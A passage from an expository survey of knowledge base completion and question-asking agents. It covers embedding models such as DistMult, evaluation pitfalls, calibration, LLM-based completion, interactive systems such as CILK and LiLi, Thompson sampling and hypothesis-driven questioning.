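Suppose the relation "located in" starts with the numbers 1 and 0.2. The stored triple scores 0.5 × 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.6, and the corrupted one scores 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. The quantity to reduce is 0.8. If training raises the relation's second number to 1, the scores become 1 and 0, and the quantity falls to zero. Real training also adjusts the entities' numbers, in small steps over many triples.

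Suppose the knowledge base is missing Chicago's location but contains other facts about Chicago, such as which leagues its teams play in. Because of these facts, Chicago's numbers are similar to Boston's. To fill the gap, the program scores every entity as a possible tail.

| Candidate | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| USA | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Chicago | 0.36 + 0.16 | 0.52 |
| Boston | 0.30 + 0.20 | 0.50 |
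| France | 0.6 − 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Paris | 0.30 − 0.20 | 0.10 |

The right answer ranks first. To test a program on many such gaps, researchers hide some stored triples and record the rank of each hidden answer, after removing other answers they know to be correct. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of 1 divided by the rank. Hits@k is the share of hidden answers ranked in the top $k$. If four answers have ranks 1, 2, 5 and 20, the MRR is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.05) / 4, or about 0.44, and Hits@10 is 75%.

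In Yang and colleagues' tests, DistMult reached an MRR of 0.83 and a Hits@10 of 94% on WordNet, a database of relations between words. On general facts from Freebase, a large public knowledge base, its scores were 0.35 and 58%.

### Why a good rank doesn't make a fact true

Suppose the small knowledge base also includes Toronto, whose baseball and basketball teams play in mostly American leagues. Training might give Toronto the numbers 0.6 and 0.3. The program then scores the USA at 0.9 and France at 0.3, so the USA ranks first, with a score almost as high as Chicago's. The right answer, Canada, isn't in the knowledge base, but a ranking always puts some candidate first, even when all of them are wrong.

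The usual test can't reveal this, because it only includes questions whose answers the researchers have hidden. It also misses a basic flaw in DistMult. Swapping the head and tail doesn't change the product, so (USA, located in, Chicago) scores 1.0, the same as (Chicago, located in, USA). The test doesn't include the reversed triple because no hidden triple places the USA in a city.

Wang, Ruffinelli and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluating Embedding Models for Knowledge Base Completion*, designed a test closer to the real task. For each relation, the program ranks every possible pair of entities, and the researchers check the top 100. On the WordNet data, DistMult had a Hits@10 of 93.7% in the usual test but scored just under 10% in the new one, so an agent that stored its top 100 predictions would add mostly false facts. All of the top 100 were hidden facts for a relation that works in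 both directions, but none were for the relation between a word and a broader one, such as "dog" and "animal".

Some predictions that count as false in this test may be true facts that the database lacks. Wang and colleagues looked for such cases among the five most common relations by working out what the full WordNet implies, and found none for DistMult. A more flexible model, ComplEx, reached 88% on the WordNet data but only 45% on the Freebase data, which rose to 62% when the researchers removed predictions with the wrong types of entity. A simple program that learned explicit rules did better on both, with 97% on WordNet and 84% on Freebase. All the methods did badly on harder versions of the two datasets, which leave out the facts that simple rules can predict.

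Both training and testing rely on the closed-world assumption, which treats any triple missing from the knowledge base as false. This is convenient, but it mislabels the true facts that completion is meant to find. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple is unknown until someone checks it.

The difference matters when an agent decides how far to trust a prediction. In *Evaluating the Calibration of Knowledge Graph Embeddings for Trustworthy Link Prediction*, Safavi, Koutra and Meij (2020) calibrated four models, which means they adjusted the models' scores to behave like probabilities. If a model is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 predictions it makes with 80% confidence are true. Under the closed-world assumption, the best adjustment for their Freebase data brought confidence to within about three percentage points of accuracy.

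Safavi and colleagues then had people check 1,152 predictions that were missing from the knowledge base and had a model confidence of at least 80%. Such predictions were true 30% of the time before calibration and 55% of the time after it. One model assigned 84% confidence to the claim that eggs suit a vegan diet. Another, after calibration, assigned 96% confidence to a triple that linked the game designer Shigeru Miyamoto to one of his company's games through a relation meant for architects. The models were still overconfident after calibration partly because it had treated every missing triple as false and used only questions with a known answer.

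### Gaps that stored facts can't fill

DistMult has no numbers for an entity that isn't in the knowledge base, so it can't predict anything about that entity. Adding the name alone doesn't help, because the program needs some facts about an entity to work out which others it resembles. The same is true of a new relation. Standard tests don't show this limit. *Progressive Knowledge Graph Completion* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2024), for example, uses hidden facts whose entities and relations all appear in the known facts.

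Completion also works best for things that the knowledge base already covers well. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph Structure and Knowledge Graph Embeddings* (2024) reports that programs are better at predicting answers that have many links to other entities. The test sets are skewed towards the same well-linked entities as the training data, so average results overstate how well programs do on obscure ones.

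*How Sharp and Bias-Robust is a Model?* (2025) proposes giving each test question the weight

$$w_q = \frac{1}{(\epsilon + \delta)^{\beta}}$$

where $\delta$ is the number of training triples that contain the missing entity, $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero, and $\beta$ sets how strongly to discount popular answers. With $\beta = 1$, an answer that appears in 1,000 training triples counts about a hundredth as much as one that appears in ten. When *Generalized Rank-based Evaluation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2026) compared six models at different values of $\beta$, the models that relied on popular facts lost their lead as $\beta$ rose.

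A better model can't fully remove this bias, because some of it comes from how people collected the facts. *No Free Delivery Service* (2024) points out that the available knowledge depends on which questions scientists choose to study and on who has internet access. Asking people doesn't necessarily remove the bias either. Players of twenty questions mostly pick famous characters, so an agent that learns from their games also collects more facts about those characters.

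### Completion by language models

A language model can draw on text it has processed, so it is not limited to entities in the knowledge base. Recent methods combine information from both sources. *ReaLM* (2025) uses residual quantisation to turn embeddings, which are lists of numbers, into short series of codes that connect them to a language model. *LLM-Based Knowledge Graph Completion Combining Discrete Structural Coding with Similar Entity Information* (2026) combines codes for an entity's place in the graph with information about similar entities.

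Like an embedding score, a fact that a model writes from memory comes without a source. One safeguard is to store the fact only if some text supports it. Kang, Fu and Zhao (2026), in *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified*, tested whether this safeguard separates true facts from false ones. They used question sets that a program answers by following triples, with some of the necessary triples deleted at random. Since they knew which triples were missing, they could check whether a fact the model filled in was correct and, separately, whether any text supported it.

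In Generate-on-Graph, the language model writes the missing fact from memory. In TGComplete, the paper's own method, the model takes a candidate fact from Wikipedia, checks whether the text supports it, and leaves the gap open if not. The table shows both methods' results on two question sets when each triple needed for an answer had a 40% chance of being deleted.

| | ComplexWebQuestions | WebQSP |
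|---|---|---|
| Added facts that matched a deleted triple, Generate-on-Graph | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| The same for TGComplete | 15.2% | 21.4% |
| Facts TGComplete rejected that were correct | 24.4% | 50.2% |

These percentages are low partly because a fact counted as correct only if it exactly matched a deleted triple. But even TGComplete would be a poor way to add permanent facts to a knowledge base, because most of the facts it added failed to match and many of the facts it rejected were correct.

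More surprisingly, between 76% and 96% of the correct facts, depending on the method and the question set, had no supporting passage in the 6,040 Wikipedia articles that the researchers searched. Many Freebase facts are database entries that no writer has put into a sentence. The search required a single passage to state the whole fact, and it didn't cover tables or the wider web, so a better search would probably find support for more of the correct facts.

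In one comparison, text supported about 4% of Generate-on-Graph's correct facts and about 4% of its incorrect ones, so a missing source did not indicate that a fact was false. This suggests that TGComplete's higher precision comes more from taking its candidate facts from text than from checking them afterwards.

The two methods answered about the same number of questions correctly, but this isn't a good measure of the quality of the facts they added. At least 95% of Generate-on-Graph's correct answers didn't depend on any unsupported added fact. A system can therefore answer questions well while adding many errors to its knowledge base.

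Kang and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter model and the larger DeepSeek-V3. They note that frontier models may know more facts, which would make writing from memory more competitive. It is less clear whether the gains extend to obscure facts, since *Protoknowledge Shapes Behaviour of LLMs in Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that language models, like embeddings, are more accurate about popular entities.

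Language models do much better on narrower tasks. In *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (2026), a model proposed links between concepts in scientific vocabularies, choosing from pairs that another method had already selected. Two experts judged 344 of 429 links correct (80%), including 85% of links within one field and 75% of links between fields. Nobody knows how many correct links the model missed, because no complete list of them exists.

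Judging whether a given text supports a fact seems even easier. *Ontology-Guided Knowledge Graph Construction from Structured Metadata and Climate Science Publications* (2026) compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash with three people on 1,000 triples from climate research. The model agreed with the majority 97.7% of the time. Approving everything would also have scored highly, because most of the triples were well supported. But after a correction for chance agreement, the model agreed with each person about as well as the people agreed with one another.

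### Asking and inferring compared

Chen and colleagues expect asking to be more accurate than inference, but they didn't run a completion program on the same gaps. No published study seems to have set out to compare the two.

The closest evidence is an incidental result from an experiment by Safavi and colleagues. People completed 678 facts about writers by choosing from five relations a model proposed. For example, they chose whether Ursula K. Le Guin won, was born in, or was married to the Locus Award. People who saw only the five options were right 90% of the time, while the model's first choice was right 63% of the time.

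However, the people could look up the answers on Wikidata or Wikipedia and had to give their source. A player who relies on memory would do worse. The model also had an advantage, because the researchers used only questions whose right answer was among its top five. The result supports Chen and colleagues' claim but doesn't show how large the difference would be in a game.

*RDF-Hunter* (2015) also suggests that people can fill gaps well. The system answers queries from DBpedia, a knowledge base extracted from Wikipedia, and sends the parts that are probably incomplete to paid workers. On 50 queries, it scored between 0.84 and 0.96 on a measure that combines the accuracy and completeness of the answers. It wasn't compared with a completion program either.

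| | Asking people | Passive completion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% when people could look up the answer | 63% on the same questions, and 55% for confident predictions of new facts |
| Cost per fact | Several answers from different people | Almost nothing once the program is trained |
| Coverage | What respondents know, limited by the number of questions | Any combination of stored entities and relations |
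| New entities | Possible if a respondent names them | Impossible for methods like DistMult |
| Starting with little data | Possible, if the agent knows what the answer is about | Poor, because there are few regularities to learn |
| Typical errors | Slips, shared misconceptions, facts under the wrong name | Plausible falsehoods and impossible combinations |

Chen and colleagues' method only partly avoids the cold-start problem, the difficulty of making predictions with little data. They say it avoids the problem because rough estimates can stand in for missing game records. Their agent can ask about an empty entry straight away once it has identified the character, but it can't identify a character whose row is empty. It also can't guess a character who isn't in the table. Asking players whom they had in mind would avoid both problems, but then there would be no guessing game.

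An agent can correct people's occasional mistakes by asking more people, but running the same model again won't correct a wrong inference, because the model will make the same prediction. If the agent stores that prediction, the model will be trained on it as if it were true in the next round. Inference is also least reliable for exceptions to a pattern, such as Toronto, which has teams in American leagues but is in Canada. An agent often needs to know these exceptions to tell similar things apart.

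### What it would cost to ask about everything

Chen and colleagues' full table has 18.2 million empty entries. The agent needs thirty answers for each, or 547 million in total. It asks three questions per game to learn new facts, so filling the table would take 182 million games, or about 50 years at 10,000 games a day.

The agent guesses the right character in only about 62% of games on this table, so discarding the answers from lost games would raise the total from 182 million games to roughly 290 million. Collecting five answers per entry instead of thirty would reduce the original 182 million to 30 million, but the typical error of an estimated share could then be as high as 22 percentage points, compared with 9 for thirty answers.

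Even these totals are too low, because they assume that players choose every character equally often. The average row has about 1,750 empty entries, which take 17,500 games to fill. If players choose a character once in every 100,000 games, the agent would have to play 1.75 billion games to fill that character's row.

Paying people would avoid the problem of obscure characters, since the agent could ask about anyone. In *Subjective Knowledge Acquisition and Enrichment Powered By Crowdsourcing* (2017), five workers each judged 200 items for a total of $6, or 3 cents per item. At that price, five answers for every empty entry would cost about $550,000, and thirty would cost $3.3 million. Obscure facts would probably cost more, because workers would have to look them up.

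By contrast, an ordinary laptop could score all 18.2 million entries in seconds using a factorisation model with 48 numbers per row and column, like the one Chen and colleagues use to choose questions. This would take about two billion multiplications.

Nobody needs the whole table. If only one empty entry in twenty is worth filling, and the agent knows which ones, the 182 million games fall to 9 million. The smaller, 500-character table has about 146,000 empty entries, and filling them would take 1.5 million games, which is practical. For larger knowledge bases, the agent needs a way to decide which facts are worth asking people about.

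### Having people check predictions

An agent can combine the two methods by having a program propose facts for people to check. Checking a fact is usually easier than supplying one, but people waste time on false proposals. In *Mobile Link Prediction* (2020), users of a phone app checked links that a program had proposed, and 27.9% were correct, compared with 12.2% for a simpler method. If each check takes five seconds, as the paper assumes, people spend 18 seconds per correct link with the better program and 41 with the simpler one.

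The five-second figure is too low when people have to look things up. Participants in Safavi and colleagues' experiment took over half a minute per fact. One group of 226 people saw only the model's five options, while another 202 also saw the model's calibrated confidence in each.

| | Without confidence scores | With confidence scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy per fact | 89.7% | 92.2% |
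| Average time per judgement | 36.9 seconds | 31.9 seconds |

The scores made people 13% faster and slightly more accurate. People did not just accept the model's first choice, which was right only 63% of the time. But the experiment had no group that saw uncalibrated scores, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from calibration. The model was also well calibrated on this data under the closed-world assumption, and every question had a correct option. If people had been checking the model's confident predictions of new facts, only about half of which are true, the scores might have misled them.

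Li and colleagues turn checking into a repeated process:

1. Train a completion model on the known facts.
2. Have it search all possible triples and propose a limited number of the most plausible ones.
3. Check the proposals and add the true ones to the knowledge base.
4. Return to step 2, retraining the model from time to time if desired.

One dataset has 14,951 entities and 1,345 relations, which makes 300 billion possible triples to search. Skipping combinations of the wrong type and discarding low scores early reduced the estimated time for a search from 243 days to 50 seconds.

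The usual ranking tests were poor predictors of which model would find the most facts. The table shows results for three models on that dataset, which started with 90% of its facts. The last column gives the share of missing facts each model found in 200 rounds, calculated from the knowledge base's final completeness.

| Model | MRR | Final completeness | Missing facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE | 0.487 | 91.3% | 13% |
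| RESCAL | 0.450 | 98.8% | 88% |
| UniBi-O(3) | 0.548 | 99.5% | 95% |

RESCAL had the worst MRR of the nine models in the study, yet it found nearly seven times as many missing facts as TransE. This is because a ranking test compares only answers to the same question, while the search has to compare facts about different relations. A score of 4 may be the highest possible for one relation but mediocre for another whose scores go up to 10. UniBi keeps all scores between −1 and 1, and Li and colleagues found that putting relations on a common scale also improved two other models.

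No people took part in this study. A program accepted proposals that were among the hidden facts and rejected all others. It never answered "unknown", and its only errors were rejecting true facts that the original dataset lacked. The hidden facts were a random sample of the known ones, which are probably easier to predict than facts nobody has entered.

Retraining on the newly confirmed facts made little difference. With one model, final completeness on the WordNet data rose only from 93.3% to 93.5%. Li and colleagues explain that the model had already ranked these facts highly, so it had little to learn from them. It would therefore learn more if people checked facts it is unsure about, even though proposing highly ranked facts adds true facts faster.

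Yi, Minot and Lee (2026), in *GRACE*, use uncertainty to decide when a check is worthwhile. Their system breaks a language model's answers into separate claims and links each one to trusted documents and to the answers that support it. It gives each claim a priority $P$, based on how new it is and how many other unresolved claims it connects, and a confidence $\sigma$, based on how closely it is linked to the trusted documents. Accepting the system's own judgement is worth $\sigma P$. Sending the claim to an expert at cost $C$ is worth $P - C$. The system therefore asks the expert only if

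$$P(1-\sigma) > C$$

Suppose a claim has a priority of 0.8 and the system's confidence is 0.7. The left side is 0.24, so the system should make a check with a cost of 0.2 but not one with a cost of 0.3. This resembles a value-of-information calculation that assumes the expert always answers and is always right. Confidence measures how close the claim is to trusted documents, not how likely it is to be true, so the system can skip a check it should have made. Claims that the expert confirms become trusted sources for later rounds, so one mistaken confirmation can lend support to other false claims. In most of the experiments, another language model with access to the full document took the expert's place.

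A prediction can also reduce the number of answers the agent needs. Suppose people answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time. If the agent starts from even odds, each matching answer multiplies the odds by 9, so it needs three to be more than 99% sure. If it starts with a prediction that is right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it needs only two answers that agree with the prediction. A prediction that is right 55% of the time, like those in Safavi and colleagues' open-world test, helps very little because it starts the agent at odds of only 1.2 to 1.

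## Asking for a few facts so that others can be inferred

A completion program such as DistMult can't predict anything about an entity or relation that is missing from its knowledge base, but it can once it has a fact or two to learn from. An agent can therefore ask people for a few facts and infer the one it lacks from them. This is most useful when the person asked doesn't know that fact but knows related ones.

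*Lifelong and Interactive Learning of Factual Knowledge in Dialogues* (Mazumder, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes CILK (Continuous and Interactive Learning of Knowledge), a system for chatbots. When a user asks something the chatbot can't look up, CILK may ask the user for related facts and then try to infer the answer from them.

### How CILK works out where Boston is

Suppose a user asks which country Boston is in, and the knowledge base contains neither Boston nor the relation "located in country".

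1. CILK says that it doesn't know what "located in country" means and asks for an example. The user replies that London is in the UK.
2. CILK asks for a fact about Boston. The user replies that Harvard University is in Boston.
3. CILK adds both facts to its knowledge base and briefly retrains its DistMult model on facts about the relation and the entity.
4. It scores every stored entity as a possible answer. The USA comes first.
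5. It compares this score with a threshold, then either answers or declines.

The model can learn numbers for the relation from the London example and numbers for Boston from the Harvard fact. If the knowledge base already describes Harvard and other American university cities, Boston's numbers should end up similar to those cities' numbers. The knowledge base must also already include the USA.

CILK sets the threshold using facts it holds out for testing. For each entity and relation, it finds the midpoint between the average score of true answers and the average score of false ones. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for the relation, and 0.8 and 0.4 for Boston, the midpoints are 0.5 and 0.6. CILK uses the higher midpoint, or zero if both are negative, so here it answers only if the USA scores above 0.6.

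CILK stores the user's facts but not its own answer, which may be wrong.

### When CILK asks

CILK always asks about an unknown entity or relation, and it also asks about known ones on which it has done badly. After each conversation, it updates a record of how highly it ranks the right answers in its test facts. If the user's question involves an entity or relation in the worst 20%, it asks for more facts.

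This rule saves the agent from having to choose among millions of empty entries, because users' own questions show which gaps matter. But CILK asks about the weakest 20% of its relations regardless of how well it handles them overall, so it may ask about relations it already handles well or skip ones it handles badly.

CILK's predecessor, LiLi, asked more specific questions. *Towards a Continuous Knowledge Learning Engine for Chatbots* (Mazumder, Ma and Liu, 2018) gives an example in which a user asks whether Obama is a citizen of the USA. LiLi first asks for an example of the "citizen of" relation, then asks how Obama is related to Honolulu and how Honolulu is related to Hawaii. The answers complete a path from Obama through Honolulu and Hawaii to the USA, which LiLi uses to judge whether the claim is true.

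| | LiLi | CILK |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants to know | Whether a given fact is true | Which entity completes a fact |
| What the agent asks for | An example of the relation, and the link between two entities it names | An example of the relation, and any fact about the entity |
| Known items it asks about | The worst 25% of relations, about half the time | The worst 20% of relations and of entities |
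| If the user can't answer | It guesses how closely the two entities are related | It can't learn an unknown item, so it can't answer correctly |

LiLi uses reinforcement learning to decide the order of its steps. It earns a reward for making an inference possible, whether or not the conclusion is right. With no questions allowed, it could attempt 47% of the queries. Allowing one question per query raised this to 97%, partly because an entity that one user has explained is already known when it comes up again.

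LiLi's questions about links come closest to asking for the fact that an inference needs, but they are hard to answer. The simulated respondent could supply only 10% of the links that connected a new entity to the knowledge base and 1% of the links missing from a path. These answers did not significantly improve LiLi's predictions. Examples of relations helped more, and the simulated respondent could always provide them.

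### How often the inferred answers were right

Mazumder and colleagues tested CILK on WordNet and on Nell, a collection of facts that a program extracted from the web. A simulated user asked CILK 1,180 questions about WordNet and 1,250 about Nell. The user had facts that the researchers had removed from CILK's knowledge base, but not the answers to its own questions. The table shows Hits@1, the percentage of questions for which CILK either ranked the right answer first or correctly declined because the answer wasn't in its knowledge base.

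| Most facts the user gave per question | WordNet | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| 1 example of the relation, 1 fact about the entity | 22.1 | 16.9 |
| 1 example, 2 facts | 23.0 | 18.1 |
| 1 example, 3 facts | 25.3 | 17.2 |
| 2 examples, 2 facts | 23.4 | 16.8 |
| 1 example, 3 facts, but no record of weak spots | 23.5 | 15.8 |

Asking for three facts about an entity instead of one gave CILK nearly 40 more correct responses on WordNet, but only about three more on Nell. Asking for a second example of the relation helped less than asking for a third fact about the entity. Mazumder and colleagues explain that relations recur in later questions more often than entities do, so CILK can collect examples of them gradually.

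Without the record of weak spots, CILK gave about 20 fewer correct responses on each dataset. The paper gives no margins of error, and differences of this size could partly be chance. CILK also asks fewer questions without the record, so the comparison doesn't show whether asking about weak spots is better than asking about the same number of randomly chosen known items.

The scores were much lower when something was missing from the knowledge base at the start, even though CILK could ask about it.

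| What was missing | WordNet | Nell |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 34.7 | 27.6 |
| The relation | 15.9 | 10.7 |
| The entity | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Both | 6.5 | 4.9 |

A user who asks about an unknown entity and an unknown relation may thus have to supply four facts for about a 5% chance of a correct response. If another user knows the answer, the system could get it by asking that user the original question. The four facts stay in the knowledge base, though, where they can help later users. Of the questions with an unknown item that CILK answered on Nell, it got 4.8% right over the first half of the test and 8.6% right over the whole test.

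Part of the problem was how CILK used the facts. A version that retrained only on facts about the entity raised the score for unknown entities on WordNet from 5.3 to 19.3. However, its score for questions with nothing missing fell from 34.7 to 26.1, and it did no better for unknown entities on Nell.

When the right answer wasn't in its knowledge base, CILK should have declined to answer, but about two-thirds of the time it gave a wrong answer. A stricter threshold for answering raised the share of correct refusals to 92% on WordNet, but CILK then answered only 20% of the questions it could have got right. *ACTC* (2023) instead sets a threshold for each relation, using a small sample of predictions that people have labelled.

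### Choosing the facts that reveal the most

CILK accepts any fact about Boston, even one unrelated to where Boston is. The agent could instead ask for the facts that would let it infer the most. Sedghi and Sabharwal (2016) do this in *Knowledge Completion for Generics using Guided Tensor Factorization* for general facts about kinds of things, such as what birds eat.

Suppose the agent knows only that an oriole is a bird. If all the other birds in its knowledge base eat insects, it assumes that orioles do too and doesn't ask. If half of them appear on farms, it can't tell whether orioles do, so that becomes a possible question. The agent then picks a set of these questions that covers many relations and entities.

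With 100 questions about orioles, this method led to 483 new facts. Choosing questions at random from all combinations led to none, and choosing only combinations of suitable types led to 83. Some of the improvement may come from facts that the agent copies from other birds without asking.

Sedghi and Sabharwal claim the usual guarantee that a greedily chosen set scores at least 63% as high as the best set, but this requires that adding a question never lowers the score, and their penalty for redundant questions can lower it. The penalty as printed also grows with the distance between the chosen items, so it discourages the variety it is meant to encourage. The results for orioles are better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

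The method depends on similar things sharing the facts in question. Birds often do, but Sedghi and Sabharwal point out that individual people differ in whom they marry and where they live. The method would therefore be less useful for inferring facts about a celebrity, or which country Boston is in.

*Deep Active Alignment of Knowledge Graph Entities and Schemata* (2023) applies a similar idea to matching the contents of two knowledge bases. The program estimates how many other matches each answer would let it infer and asks people about the pairs with the highest estimates.

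### Choosing facts by Thompson sampling

An agent that tries to collect as many true facts as possible by always asking about the one it thinks most likely to be true might keep confirming one kind of fact and never discover others. *Probabilistic Knowledge Graph Construction* (Kim, Xie and Ong, 2016) addresses this with Thompson sampling, which adds a controlled amount of randomness to the agent's choice of questions.

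Their model gives each entity $i$ a list of numbers $e_i$ and each relation $k$ a grid of numbers $R_k$, and scores a triple as

$$e_i^\top R_k\, e_j$$

The agent keeps several complete sets of numbers that could explain the answers so far, and gives more weight to those that predicted the answers well. Before each question, it draws one set at random according to these weights, treats it as correct, and asks about the triple with the highest score. It then updates all the sets with the answer.

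Suppose triple A has an estimated score of 0.8 with a typical error of 0.05, while triple B has an estimated score of 0.5 with a typical error of 0.3. An agent that goes by the estimates always prefers A. If the agent instead draws a random score for each triple, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, B comes out ahead about 16% of the time, so the agent sometimes explores it. If B's typical error were also 0.05, B would almost never come out ahead. The agent therefore explores mainly where it is uncertain and otherwise relies on its estimates.

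Kim and colleagues tested the method on three small knowledge bases covering family relationships, medicine and nations. The agent started with no facts and asked about one triple at a time. In the medical data, fewer than one in a hundred possible triples are true, so an agent that asks at random is told "no" almost every time.

Thompson sampling found more true triples than choosing at random, always asking about the triple with the highest expected score, or always asking about the most ambiguous one. On the medical data, asking about the triple with the highest expected score found even fewer true triples than asking about the most ambiguous one. Kim and colleagues suggest that an agent that starts with no facts has little knowledge to exploit.

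Even with the extra facts, the model's accuracy on hidden triples was only comparable to that of the other methods. Thompson sampling is designed to find true facts, not facts that help the model infer others, so it may find facts the model could already have predicted.

A model that predicts facts better doesn't necessarily choose better questions. When Kim and colleagues also trained the model on chains of facts, it predicted missing triples better but found fewer true ones by asking. They explain that choosing questions depends more on knowing how uncertain each prediction is.

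### Learning when to ask a teacher

*Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2016) studied whether a bot can learn when a question is worth asking. A teacher asks the bot about films, and the bot earns 1 point for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one. Before answering, it can ask one question, such as "What's the answer?", but it loses $c$ points for asking.

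If the bot's chance of being right is $p$ without asking and $q$ with it, the expected rewards are $2p - 1$ and $2q - 1 - c$. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

$$q - p > \frac{c}{2}$$

If asking a question carries a penalty of 0.5, the question has to raise the chance of a right answer by more than 25 percentage points. The bot didn't know this formula or the two probabilities, but reinforcement learning trained it to behave accordingly. Bots with gaps in their knowledge asked often when the penalty was small and less often as it grew. Bots with all the relevant facts stopped asking at a lower penalty. Unlike CILK's fixed 20%, this rule takes the teacher's patience into account.

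The bots' training in when to ask used only a simulated teacher. In a separate test, paid workers played the teacher in about 10,000 training dialogues. When the bot lacked the fact it needed, it answered 80% of questions correctly if it had asked for the answer earlier in the conversation, and 31% if it never asked. A bot that had learned from dialogues with questions but could not ask during the test got 14% right. These figures are the best of ten runs, so typical results would be lower.

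The teacher in these dialogues knew the answer and gave it to the bot, so the test measures whether the bot can remember and use what it hears. That is easier than CILK's task of inferring an answer that the user doesn't know.

### What these systems assume about respondents

CILK relies on users to supply true facts. Mazumder and colleagues explicitly do not address false ones, whether users give them by mistake or on purpose. One false fact could do a lot of damage, because CILK may have only one example of an unfamiliar relation. If the user says that London is in France, CILK trains on that before it answers.

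CILK also can't answer correctly if the user has no relevant fact to give, as the researchers acknowledge. Their simulated user had a large store of relevant facts.

CILK asks the same people who wanted to know the answer. They have a reason to cooperate, but they may know little about the subject. Someone who knows that Harvard is in Boston probably also knows that Boston is in the USA, but a user who has never heard of Boston can't help. The simulation avoids this problem by removing the answer from the user's knowledge and leaving related facts in place. Real people who don't know the answer probably also know fewer related facts, so CILK would get less useful information from them.

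An agent with many users can ask another user. In their book *Lifelong and Continual Learning Dialogue Systems* (2022), Mazumder and Liu argue that an assistant such as Siri or Alexa could become very knowledgeable by learning a tiny amount from each user. They had earlier proposed that CILK could check facts from one user with other users, but the 2019 system doesn't do this.

### Checking answers before storing them

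*Lexical Acquisition through Implicit Confirmations over Multiple Dialogues* (Ono, Takeda and colleagues, 2017) describes a chatbot that talks about food and guesses the type of any dish it doesn't know. It works the guess into a remark. For example, if a user mentions tempura soba, the chatbot says that Japanese food is healthy and treats the reply as evidence about whether the dish is Japanese. It repeats this with other users and stores the guess only once its confidence is high enough.

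A single reply is weak evidence of whether a chatbot's guess is right. If the chatbot wrongly guesses that pandoro, an Italian cake, is Japanese and says that it sometimes wants Japanese food, the user may just reply "Me too" without correcting it. On 1,956 replies from 98 paid workers, a program that used the whole exchange judged 72% of guesses correctly, compared with 55% for one that looked only for words of agreement or disagreement.

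Ono and colleagues found that combining several users' replies made the program more precise. If each judgement were right 72% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority of five would be right 86% of the time. The real improvement may be smaller, because all the users respond to the same remark, and an ambiguous remark can mislead the program each time.

Many recent language-model agents store what users tell them in long-term memory. *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of conversations with language models, describes learning from users during a conversation as an unsolved problem, partly because users could supply false or malicious information. The memory system in *From Lossy to Verified* (2026) has a language model check each fact before storing it, but one of the criteria is that the fact rests on what someone said in the conversation, and a user's false statement that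 Boston is in Canada can meet it.

Agents don't always record conversations correctly. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) searched the memories of two agents for proposals that the user had never acknowledged, and found that 86% to 100% of those stored were recorded as confirmed information. An agent that stores its own guesses this way can later mistake them for a person's answers. To prevent this, *DyadMem* (2026), a test of agents' long-term memory, counts something as a fact only if the user stated it, not if it comes from the assistant's output or a search result. A user's mistake can still be counted as a fact under this rule.

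*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) has the agent check a stored claim only when it is about to use it. The agent considers where the claim came from and chooses among checks that differ in effort and reliability. If it can't confirm the claim well enough, it can decline to act. The agent avoids checking facts it never uses, but a false fact can stay in memory until the agent needs it.

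Asking other users remains the most direct way to catch one person's mistake, but it isn't always acceptable. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) counts a memory as inadmissible if it belongs to someone other than the person the agent is serving. An agent can safely ask a second user whether Boston is in the USA, but asking whether the first user's sister has moved there would reveal something private.

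## Language models that write and choose their own questions

An agent built on a language model can write any question and interpret an answer in any wording. But unlike Learning-to-Ask, it has no complete set of candidates and no recorded answers from which to calculate expected information gain. Most recent methods use the model's own guesses for both instead.

### Sample, simulate and score

Suppose an agent is compiling a local history and wants to record what a demolished building used to be. It is talking to a resident who was a small child at the time. The resident never knew what the building was, but remembers it. The agent repeats these steps:

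1. Sample hypotheses. The model lists possibilities that fit what it has learned so far. Here they are a school, a chapel, a cinema and a bakery, which the agent treats as equally likely.
2. Write candidate questions that might separate the hypotheses.
3. Simulate the answers. The model predicts how the resident would answer each question if each hypothesis were true.
4. Score each question, usually by its expected information gain.
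5. Ask the best question and update the list of hypotheses.
6. Stop when one hypothesis is left, when the questions run out, or when no question is worth asking.

The table shows invented predictions for three questions. The percentages are the chance of a "yes".

| | School | Chapel | Cinema | Bakery | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did people pay for anything inside? | 5% | 5% | 95% | 95% | 0.71 bits |
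| Did it smell of baking? | 5% | 5% | 5% | 95% | 0.56 bits |
| Did the owner have other buildings? | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 bits |

The agent asks the first question, and the resident says yes. A yes would be very unlikely if the building had been a school or a chapel, so the agent discards both. The model then adds two hypotheses that fit the answer, a pub and a bank. If the resident next says the building was busiest in the evening, only the cinema and the pub remain.

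The question about the owner scores zero because the model can't connect the answer to any hypothesis. The resident may know the answer, and it may be worth recording, but the agent will never ask. The loop therefore suits information seeking, but an agent needs a separate reason to ask about facts the model makes no predictions about, such as Learning-to-Ask's preference for empty entries.

### How BED-LLM decides what is still possible

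Language models are surprisingly bad at the first step, proposing possible answers. Choudhury and colleagues asked a model 200 times to name a famous person who fitted two earlier answers, and it kept returning to a few names, such as Vincent van Gogh. Models also make suggestions that contradict what they have been told. In one game, GPT-4o-mini had been told that the person was male and known for work on civil rights or social justice, but its fifteen suggestions still included two women, Angela Davis and Rosa Parks.

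BED-LLM, their method, corrects the model's list in four ways:

- It requests a whole list at once, with instructions to vary whatever the clues leave open. A model repeats itself less when it can see what it has already written.
- It checks each hypothesis against every earlier answer. If the model gives the answer a probability below 20% under that hypothesis, BED-LLM discards the hypothesis.
- It keeps the survivors for the next turn and adds new ones, aiming for at least fifteen.
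- It gives all the survivors equal weight, whatever the model thinks of their chances.

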